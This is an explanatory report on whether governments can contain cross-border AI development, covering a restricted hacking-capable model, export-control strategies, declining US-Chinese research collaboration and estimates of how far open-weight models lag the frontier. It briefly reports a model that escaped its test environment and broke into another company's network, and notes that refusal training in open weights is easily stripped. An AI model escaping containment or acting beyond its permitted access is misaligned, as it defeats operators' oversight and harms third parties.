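# Can a government contain AI that is developed across borders? Accepting diffusion compared with defence, norms and talent

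## The choice a government faces and the terms it turns on

Governments have long limited the spread of valuable or dangerous technology with export licences, secrecy rules and treaties. These methods don't fit artificial intelligence well, because companies and researchers in many countries build it from chips, software and ideas that cross borders, and the finished product is a computer file. The debate over AI diffusion is about how far a government can still limit who obtains advanced AI, and what it should do where it can't. Diffusion here means the spread of a capability beyond its first developer, whether because other developers replicate it or because users adopt it.

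A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let trusted security teams get ahead of attackers.

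Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking full control of the network requires a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and was the first to do so. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly defended systems and does not show what the model could do against well-defended ones.

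In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models comparable to its own within 6 to 12 months. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reported that the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) similarly warned in June that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away.

By then the US government had gone further than a warning. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, to the general public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that within days the government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. Anthropic complied by shutting both models off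 for all customers. The order applied to only one American company, and in November Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. British testers found that it matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that it refused none of the testers' hacking tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42 to run.

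Suppose an official in London had foreseen all of this in April. Britain had no authority over Anthropic or Moonshot. It could still have asked for early access to the American model and repaired its own networks, or pressed allies to keep chips from Chinese developers. It could also have sought an agreement with Beijing on what developers should publish, spent its money on hiring researchers, or done nothing. Which of these is worth doing depends largely on how developers make an AI capability and how others copy it.

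### What goes into a model, and what comes out

Advanced AI has four main inputs. Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they supply. Data is the text, code, images and records from which a model learns. Algorithms are the designs of models and the methods for training them. Talent is the people who can put the other three together. They were scarce enough by 2018 that new PhDs could command $300,000 to $500,000 a year, according to *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

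A model starts training as a very large set of numbers with no useful pattern. An algorithm runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, using thousands of chips for the largest models. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model.

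A government can keep some parts of AI at home more easily than others. Customs officers can count chips at a port, but they can do little about an idea in a published paper or a researcher who takes a job abroad. CNAS noted that significant advances in AI need a great deal of hardware, which spreads slowly, but produce software, which in some cases spreads easily. AI also has an enormous commercial market to draw it abroad, whereas stealth aircraft stayed hard to copy for decades partly because the technology had only military uses.

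Much therefore depends on whether a developer releases the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps them on its own machines and users send in requests. It can watch for misuse, screen requests and answers with separate filters, ban users, fix faults and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer has none of these powers over the copies. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary by George Balston for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes weights as "very expensive to produce, but trivial to copy". The copies retain any training to refuse harmful requests, but users can easily remove it. Balston cites researchers who did so with a small Meta model in about five minutes, for under a dollar.

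Open weights are not free to use. RUSI estimates that renting the eight high-end chips needed to run a leading open-weight model of July 2026 costs £31,000 to £34,000 a month, though many users avoid this by paying a hosting company for access. Openness has benefits as well as risks. A hospital or ministry can run such a model without sending its data to a foreign supplier, and researchers can do safety work that requires the weights themselves. AISI lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It also found that the frontier (the most capable systems at a given time) has so far been closed, and in July 2026 it put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability.

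### The acceptance view and the shaping view

The acceptance view holds that advanced AI capabilities will spread whatever a government does, so policy should not try to contain them. Its best argument is that a rival needs only one path to a capability, so a government would have to block them all. Better algorithms can make up for part of a chip shortage, and if an American company withholds its model weights, a Chinese company may publish its own. Controls also harm the country that imposes them, because its firms lose sales, its partners take offence, and the states it shuts out have another reason to build substitutes. On this view, a delay of a few months does not justify that harm.

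On the shaping view, the outcome of the competition is not fixed, and targeted measures can change how fast and how far AI spreads, and with what consequences. Someone who holds this view can accept that a downloadable equivalent of Mythos was coming. The months between April and November still mattered, because defenders with early access could use them to find and fix flaws. A group that has a model's weights and can run one copy is also in a different position from a state with a large AI industry that can run a million. Governments also differ in how they use the same invention. CNAS recalls that Britain built the first aircraft carrier, but its navy at first saw the ship as a base for spotter planes to assist the battleships. The United States and Japan saw it as a floating airfield, and within a generation the battleship had lost its dominance.

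Containment, in the strict sense, is an attempt to keep a capability from some set of actors indefinitely. Delaying their access or limiting how much of the capability they get are different aims. On the acceptance view, containment cannot work, but the shaping view does not depend on it working. The two camps often argue past each other, with one side proving that a control will eventually leak when the other never claimed otherwise. They actually disagree about whether a leaky control does enough good to justify its drawbacks.

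"Accepting diffusion" is also ambiguous, because people recommend it for different reasons. Some are resigned: they think the capability will arrive, a government can't stop it, and officials should focus on something else. Others want to promote exports, reasoning that if foreigners will have advanced AI anyway, they had better buy it from us. A third group wants to prepare by fixing software and hardening institutions before the capability becomes common. Preparation and promotion conflict, because preparing calls for as long an adaptation buffer as possible (the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available), while exporters have good reason to hurry. Preparation also fits within the shaping view, since it changes the consequences of spread even when it doesn't change the speed. So even if a government found that spread was inevitable, it would still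 have to choose among these courses.

### Winter-Levy's three strategies for American exports

The United States has had to argue about this more concretely than most countries because it has had the most to export. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace mapped that argument in *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published in December, just before the second Trump administration took office. The immediate question was how much advanced AI to share with countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and India, which are neither close allies nor adversaries. Winter-Levy conducted dozens of interviews with companies, officials and analysts, and sorted the answers into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. Winter-Levy calls these groupings crude and notes that one person might well favour controls on chips but oppose them on software.

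A strategy of control would keep the most advanced chips, large computing clusters and frontier model weights within a small club of close allies. Its main supporters were national security officials and analysts who expected very rapid progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case most clearly in a memo of June 2024. On this view, if AI might drive explosive economic growth and design new weapons within a few years, a data centre in the Gulf is a strategic asset in another country. The host state could steal the weights or, once AI's importance became clear, seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The strategy rests on a belief that breakthroughs are near and may come abruptly, opening a gap between the first movers and everyone else that would make even a brief lead very valuable.

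Winter-Levy uses "diffusion" to mean a strategy of pushing American AI into foreign markets as fast as possible, though elsewhere the word means the spread itself. Most of the strategy's support came from business. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed controls on model weights, and chipmakers were sceptical of wider controls on hardware. Analysts who expected slower change also provided arguments for it. They thought AI was more like electricity than the atomic bomb and would take decades to spread through economies and armies. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy quotes, found that general-purpose technologies had "broad, delayed" effects on the balance of power. If so, a state gains more from using an invention widely than from having it first, and delaying a rival by a year accomplishes little. The cautionary example is Britain's export controls on textile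 machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mostly shrank the market for British firms.

Under a strategy of leverage, Washington would sell chips to other countries, but on conditions. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted the conditions to concern AI itself, such as securing model weights against theft and reporting incidents. Traditional foreign policy specialists wanted broader conditions, from dropping the Chinese supplier Huawei to granting military access. The Biden administration was gradually moving towards this strategy at the end of its term. Winter-Levy attributes no particular belief about the pace of AI to the strategy's supporters. The strategy depends instead on how long other countries will need American chips before Chinese factories can supply them. If Washington overestimates that need, it will lose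 the deal and perhaps the partner.

These strategies line up only partly with the acceptance and shaping views. Control looks like containment, but its advocates mostly defend it as a way to preserve a lead by delaying others. They therefore belong on the shaping side, though their estimate of how much a delay helps is unusually high. Leverage belongs there too. Supporters of diffusion share the acceptance view's premise that lockdown is futile, but they also say that quick exports will decide whose cloud services, technical standards and political values the world adopts. They would have no reason to rush if they thought the outcome was fixed. They accept that the capability will spread and hope to shape who supplies it.

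The map also has gaps, as one would expect from a study of exports. It omits both accepting diffusion and defending against capabilities that have already spread. It includes skilled immigration and research funding only as domestic reforms that nearly all the analysts and companies in the debate supported. It also applies only to governments that have something to withhold, which excludes most of the world's governments.

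### Three worries that call for different policies

Part of the disagreement about containment comes from people having different dangers in mind.

One danger is the power of a rival state. This power is relative, and depends on how capable China's systems are compared with America's, how many copies each country can run, and how well each country's army and industry use them. A policy against this danger has a frontier target, meaning an aim defined relative to the best current systems, and it can succeed without keeping any particular ability from the rival. If the rival reaches today's level after the leader has moved on, the policy may have succeeded. For example, Martin noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, but both failed on AISI's hardest simulated network, and by December two newer OpenAI models had broken into it.

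Small groups can misuse AI without having the best model in the world. A gang that wants to empty bank accounts only needs one that is good enough. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described a report of a single hacker who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. A government worried about such misuse has a fixed-capability target, meaning that it is concerned with a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, however cheap that ability becomes. This target gets harder to meet over time, because the dangerous level stays the same as the frontier advances and the cost of reaching it falls. A single release of open weights, which is irreversible, can also undo years of restriction. Delay can still help the government, but it should use the time it gains.

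The remaining worry is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues something its operators did not want and they fail to correct or stop it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July in which a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Booz Allen is a consultancy urging the government to speed up AI for both attack and defence, so its conclusions deserve some caution, but the incident illustrates why export rules are a poor answer to this risk. It began in a test and required no spy, thief or criminal, so a country could keep its models from all foreigners and still have the same problem. Reducing this risk depends on how developers test and supervise their systems, and on whether competitors can agree to be careful at the same time.

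Restrictions may still affect that last point, but people who fear loss of control disagree about whether they help or hurt. One argument for controls, which Winter-Levy reports, is that sharing compute and weights could turn a two-way race into one among three or more players and leave all of them less room for testing. But CNAS warned in 2018 that sharper competition could lead countries to neglect safety, and a state cut off from chips may well conclude that it faces sharper competition. Whether an export control makes AI safer in this sense depends on whether the excluded state drops out of the race or competes harder.

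## How far AI research crosses borders

A state that loses its supply of foreign chips can still read foreign papers, so how much a government can withhold depends on how AI knowledge travels. AI research crosses borders in at least five ways. Researchers write papers with colleagues in other countries, publish papers and code that others can use, and move abroad to study or work. Companies run laboratories in several countries, and investors fund foreign start-ups.

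Some of these channels require people to deal with each other. Co-authors exchange drafts and results, migrants join new colleagues, and the staff of a multinational laboratory share an employer. Reading a paper or downloading code requires no contact with the author. Investment may or may not involve technical exchange. A fund may send money and learn nothing technical, but *AI entanglements*, a study of European-Chinese ties by the Berlin think tank MERICS, points out that early-stage investors can also bring expertise to the companies they back.

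Researchers who work together learn things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed or how the team rescued an unstable training run. MERICS warns that joint research may transfer knowledge even when the published results are open to everyone. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, found that AI scientists who move between China and the US keep working with colleagues in the country they left. If fewer scientists move, joint papers will probably become rarer.

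### Kania's account of entanglement

In *Technological entanglement* (2018), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Elsa Kania, an analyst affiliated with CNAS, argued that the United States and China were competing as states while their companies, investors and researchers stayed closely tied to one another. She thought talk of an AI arms race, already common by then, overlooked these ties. *Technological Entanglement?*, an article in China Brief, had given examples a few months earlier. Between 2012 and mid-2017, investors based in China backed American technology companies in 641 deals worth $19 billion. Baidu, Tencent and Huawei were setting up AI laboratories and research partnerships in the United States, and Google had just opened its first AI laboratory in China.

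Kania saw in this a dilemma for open societies, which owe much of their scientific strength to letting researchers publish freely and choose their own partners. The Chinese party-state had shown that it could co-opt private companies and universities for national and military purposes, often without disclosing it. An Australian university might therefore end up helping the Chinese army to modernise, or the police to monitor people, through ordinary-looking research. Screening projects by topic does not remove the problem because, as MERICS observes, the same computer vision methods can help to diagnose cancer and to pick out the faces of a particular ethnic group. Governments have to weigh the ideas and people they would lose by banning such work against the risk of strengthening a rival by permitting all of it.

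The China Brief article recommended countering the abuses while keeping most of the openness, because America's ability to attract global talent was one of its main advantages. This argument concerns the harm of cutting ties, and it supports the acceptance view less than the word "entanglement" suggests. Governments and companies have cut many of the ties that Kania described. Google and IBM later closed their AI laboratories in China, according to MERICS. Washington has since curbed private investment in Chinese AI start-ups and restricted joint research, as The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) recounts.

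### The decline in US-Chinese joint research

ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (November 2025) is the largest count of joint research over time, covering more than 7 million papers in 74 technologies. Joint work between American and Chinese researchers grew for decades, peaked in 2019 and then fell. Nearly half of China's international collaborations involved scientists in the United States in 2016, compared with just over a quarter now. The United States is still China's largest single partner, and its share fell partly because China now works more with other countries, including Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

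ASPI also wanted to know whether collaboration had kept up with the growth of research as a whole, and for this it uses a measure of intensity:

I = C / √(R_A × R_B)

C measures joint work by countries A and B, weighted so that a paper by one American and one Australian counts for more than the same paper with three Germans added. R_A and R_B are the two countries' total research outputs. The square root of their product, the geometric mean, keeps the larger country from dominating the result.

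Suppose two countries produce 100 and 400 papers, and their weighted joint output is 10. The square root of 100 × 400 is 200, so the intensity is 10/200, or 5%. If the second country's output grows to 1,600 while joint output stays at 10, the square root becomes 400 and the intensity falls to 2.5%. Growth in one country's output can therefore lower the measure even when joint output has not changed.

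ASPI states that the intensity of US-Chinese collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level, which would still mean roughly four times as much joint work as in 2005, or more. China's share of the world's output in these fields rose from 13% to nearly 40% over the period, and the total number of papers grew fivefold, so Chinese output must have grown about fifteenfold. Even if American output had not grown at all, joint work would have had to increase almost fourfold to keep the intensity constant. The fall since 2019 is real, because it appears in the unadjusted volume of joint work, but the adjusted figures make the break look more complete than it is.

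ASPI attributes the decline to policies that democracies adopted to protect their research, and notes that the peak coincided with the US Justice Department's China Initiative. The timing alone can't establish that the policies caused the decline, because the pandemic began within months of the peak, and MERICS thinks it probably slowed European-Chinese co-authorship in 2020.

### Figures for AI alone

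ASPI's 74 technologies include fields far from AI, such as nanomaterials, but studies of AI alone point to a similar date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They place the peak of international collaboration between 2017 and 2021 and describe the years since as a "strategic bifurcation". According to The Wire China, collaboration between the United States and China peaked in 2019 in these data too.

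Countries still do a large amount of AI research together. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites a Georgetown University count of more than 46,000 joint US-Chinese AI papers in a decade, more than for any other pair of countries. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reports that Daniel Hook of the company Digital Science found that China had become the top AI collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union, and that each of them relied on joint work more than China did.

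Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, help to reconcile these findings. Using about 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, they compared the number that the United States and China wrote together with the number expected if each had spread its international work at random. They estimated the expected number by averaging 500 random networks for each year, in which every country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and of joint papers. Their benchmark counts only international papers, so a boom in purely domestic Chinese research can't lower the result as it lowers ASPI's intensity.

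The number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers grew, but the expected number grew faster. Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern in how often the two countries cited each other. The gap between actual and expected numbers had been growing since the 2000s, long before the China Initiative, so recent American policy can't fully explain it. Their raw count of joint papers rose steadily until their data ended in 2021, which suggests that the 2019 peak depends partly on the database and counting method.

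Most AI papers still come from within one country. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a news story on a Chinese index of AI research, reports that about 60% of AI papers involve collaboration between institutions and 29.9% involve international collaboration.

### Europe's ties with China

Europe's joint AI research with China was still growing when American ties with China had begun to weaken. MERICS identified 36,951 English-language AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China and one in Europe. The annual number more than doubled from 2017 to 2021. Over those years, joint papers grew from about 5% to 10% of Europe's AI output, but only from 6% to 8% of China's output in English, because Chinese researchers were publishing so many more papers overall. Joint papers make up an even smaller share of China's total AI output, since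 about 80% of its AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals.

Britain accounted for almost half of the joint papers. By 2021, Chinese partners contributed to 21% of all British AI papers, while British partners contributed to about 3% of China's English-language ones. Australia had a similar imbalance. UTS (2019), a University of Technology Sydney study, found that about a third of Australian AI papers had authors from Chinese institutions, while 3.3% of Chinese AI papers had Australian authors. A middle-sized country that unilaterally ends joint research with China therefore loses a large share of its own AI research but deprives China of only a small share.

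There are still reasons to end some of this research collaboration. MERICS found that 16,386 of the European-Chinese papers involved a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties with. Many of these papers dealt with medicine or the environment, but others were harder to defend. In 2022, for example, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich wrote a paper with colleagues at a Chinese military university on extracting data from remote sensing images, which automated targeting systems need to do. MERICS concluded that governments should stop the worst partnerships and let the rest continue, and that some leakage was unavoidable.

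Investment was a much smaller channel. Between 2017 and 2022, investors from China and Hong Kong took part in 1.2% of investments in European AI companies, and European investors took part in 3.7% of investments in Chinese ones. MERICS suspects that it undercounted Chinese money routed through other countries. Company laboratories mattered more than investment. About a fifth of the joint papers had an author from a company. Siemens chose Beijing in 2019 for its first AI laboratory outside Germany, and Huawei was hiring prominent European scientists for laboratories in cities such as Zurich, Paris and London.

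### Whether shared research means that knowledge can't be held back

Most of the evidence that AI research is transnational concerns channels that need contact, and governments have shown that they can narrow those, so someone who holds the acceptance view can't conclude from these ties that no government can hold AI knowledge back. The main reason to expect knowledge to spread anyway is that published papers, code and model weights would cross borders even if no two countries ever wrote a paper together. Changes in co-authorship are therefore poor evidence of whether containment is working or must fail.

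Gallo and colleagues found a group of country pairs that cited each other's AI research more over time, relative to the benchmark, while writing fewer papers together. A dispute over NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, shows how this can happen. In March 2026 its organisers announced that they would not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. They withdrew the rule four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then, The Wire China reports, Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott, and one of them kept to its decision not to count papers at that year's conference as an academic achievement. NeurIPS puts its papers online for anyone to read, so Chinese researchers who stayed away could still read the work, but they missed conversations and perhaps future partners.

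A bill before the US Congress has the same limit, because the blacklisted Chinese entities it targets could still read whatever American researchers published. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), a commentary opposing the bill in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes it as barring American researchers from using federal funds to work with those entities. The ban would cover joint projects and papers, data sharing, staff exchanges and joint supervision of students.

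Still, scientists may not use a paper even when they have access to it. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examined papers by teams in China across science and engineering from 2011 to 2019, comparing the share of their references that went to American work with the share that went to British work. The comparison with Britain accounts for Chinese scientists' declining reliance on foreign research in general. After 2016, the American share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5% of its usual level. For recent papers among the most cited 1% in their field, the fall was 3.2 points. American teams did not cite Chinese work significantly less.

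Flynn and colleagues interpret this as a real loss of knowledge, because a change in citing habits alone should have affected old and new papers alike. That is plausible but not conclusive, because authors worried about politics might avoid citing prominent new American work in particular. If the interpretation is right, political tension can slow the flow of knowledge even when it remains open to everyone, as the shaping view would predict. But the same study found that scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research published about as much afterwards as comparable colleagues who had relied on British research. Paper counts are a crude measure of ability, and the data end before the current generation of AI models, so neither finding settles the question for AI.

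Restrictions on joint research do almost nothing to prevent misuse by criminals once someone has published a model that is good enough. Contact with foreign researchers helps more when a state wants to learn how to build the next frontier model. Yet Moonshot released its rival to Mythos 5 seven years after US-Chinese collaboration had peaked by ASPI's count. By then China had a very large research community, and developers elsewhere were borrowing from it. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen models had changed practices across the industry. Rao's example also points to a weakness in the claim that knowledge must spread. Others could learn from these models because their makers chose to publish, and a developer can choose not to.

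## How quickly a new AI capability spreads

Even a developer that publishes nothing may keep its lead only briefly, because rivals can work out similar methods themselves. A government that wants to delay those rivals needs to know how long they would take if it did nothing, and what they could do with the capability.

A new capability spreads in three stages. First achievement is when one developer has a system that can do the task, whether or not anyone outside the company knows. Replication is when other developers build systems that can do it too. Adoption is when users put the capability to work, as when a bank has a model search its software for flaws or a gang uses one to break into the bank. Moonshot published a model that matched Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic released it, which is a rough measure of how long replication took but not of how long armies or criminals will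 need to learn to use such models well.

Anyone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to replicate it, so the important date for a criminal group is when a good enough model is first released openly.

### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

Some military inventions spread within a few years, while others stay with one or two countries for decades. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain the difference. According to the theory, the speed of spread depends on the financial and organisational demands an innovation makes on its adopters. He later applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018).

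The financial demands of adopting an innovation depend on what each unit of hardware costs and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted to ship goods, so no army could keep a lasting advantage in them. The organisational demands are high when an innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. Aircraft carriers are expensive and very hard to operate. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, the Chinese navy had worked on it for two decades and was only beginning to become competent.

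Organisation can matter even when everyone has the equipment. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. Changes in organisation are often hardest for the leading power, because its officers have built their careers on the old way of fighting.

Horowitz gave several reasons why being first in AI might bring only a short-lived advantage. A trained algorithm is software, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Companies around the world have a commercial motive to copy one another, and some developers publish their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. An army could get much of what it needs from companies in its own country. If rival armies had AI of similar quality, they would have to compete on how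 many machines they had or how they used them. In 1940 both sides in the Battle of France had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won with a better plan for using them together.

Horowitz also described a scenario in which AI spreads slowly. The most important military uses might have no civilian counterpart, as with software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Commercial products also lack the protection against jamming and hacking that systems in the field would need. Rivals would have to steal such technology or develop it themselves. If companies in most countries also remained unable to afford the computing power, AI would mostly benefit states that were already powerful, although power could still shift among them.

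Horowitz wrote about systems that each do a narrow task, and left open which scenario would come true. Events since then fit parts of both. The models whose hacking skills alarmed governments in 2026 came from commercial developers, and an open-weight rival followed within months. But training the best models has become more expensive, so only a few companies can do it, though many people can run the trained models.

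### How to compute a capability lag

A capability lag is the time between one group of models reaching a level of performance and another group matching it. Measuring it with a single test is easy, but models soon reach the top score on most tests, and two models have often not taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this problem by putting models and tests on one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows this formula:

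score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of the model and D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 88%, and a model one unit below it about 12%.

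Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduced those scores most closely. Because many models had taken several of the tests, the method could compare even models that had no test in common. The method treats capability as a single number, which is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

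Ho's research group, Epoch AI, computes lags using a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index.

Three models in Epoch's data show how this works. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scores 153.5. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. If these were the only models, the lag on the day Kimi K2.6 came out would have been five months, because the frontier was last at its level just before Gemini 3 Pro's release. By 28 May, with no better open model, the lag would have been more than six months. The lag grows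 by a day each day until a better open model arrives, so its average over all days is longer than its average on release days.

The result also depends on what "clearly better" means, because the scores have margins of error. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and treats the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. Under a stricter rule that the open model's main score must be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

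### Estimates of the lag and why they differ

Epoch has made similar estimates for other groups and skills. One compares Chinese models with American ones, and Barry reports another, for hacking ability, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. *How far behind are open models?* looks at 17 benchmarks separately and measures the time from when a closed model first passes a certain score to when an open model does.

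| Comparison | Date or period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
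| Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days (64 at release) | Raschka |
| Best American open model (Amazon Ergo), general ability | 3 December 2026 | 177 days (175 at release) | Raschka |

Raschka's figures are the newest for general ability, but a lag of 64 days at release does not establish that open models are steadily catching up. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on one index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast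 very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Epoch found an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, but only three months for open models between January 2023 and October 2025. This difference is larger than one would expect, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Part of the reason is that the best open models were not always Chinese. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it, and *How far behind are open models?* also found a much larger gap for Chinese open models before Llama 3.1 came out that July. Epoch's method of matching models probably matters too, because its Chinese estimate counts two models as equal only if they are within one point of each other. None of these figures shows how much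 of the Chinese lag is due to a shortage of chips.

Public and private benchmarks give different estimates of how far open models lag because developers can see the questions on public ones. The questions may end up in a model's training data, or developers may tune a model until it does well on them. *How far behind are open models?* attributes the shorter lag on public benchmarks to open developers doing more of this, and suggests that the gap in real work is probably larger still. But the private results could exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, whose technical errors can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. The private estimate is the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar problems, but it may be somewhat too high.

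The lag also varies with the skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability when it came out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined its hacking ability, where it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Within hacking, AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks and just under seven months on long simulated attacks, though it had fewer tests of the long attacks. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. After testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

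Unreleased models make the true lag longer than these figures suggest. Each estimate measures the lag from when the public can first use a closed model, but companies may have had the capability for months by then. Some models, such as Mythos Preview, never go on general sale. Epoch warns that its own estimate may be too low for this reason, and Raschka notes the same gap in the data.

All these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open models, but an official preparing for today's best closed model needs to know when open models will match it. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched it on several tests 4.3 months later. Nobody could have known that lag when o1-preview came out. Past lags are a poor guide if the leaders have just made an unusual advance. In July 2026 AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate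 whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The open match for Mythos 5 did come within the earlier range.

An open model can also match a frontier model's benchmark score without being as useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement about it, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. But many users don't need a frontier model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, but that either will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

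### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

Whether a lag of a few months is enough depends on what a government wants to prevent. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains this with two cost trends. Training the world's best model costs more each year because developers keep using more compute, but once someone has reached a given level of capability, reaching it again gets cheaper.

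A policy that targets the frontier benefits from the rising cost of reaching it. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they may reduce the number of countries and companies that can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. A policy that targets a fixed capability becomes harder to enforce as the cost of reaching that capability falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

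One objection is that the frontier also matters for misuse, because defenders with the best model can protect themselves against attackers with an older one. Toner accepts that this can work in some cases, but sees it as one part of preparing for capabilities to spread.

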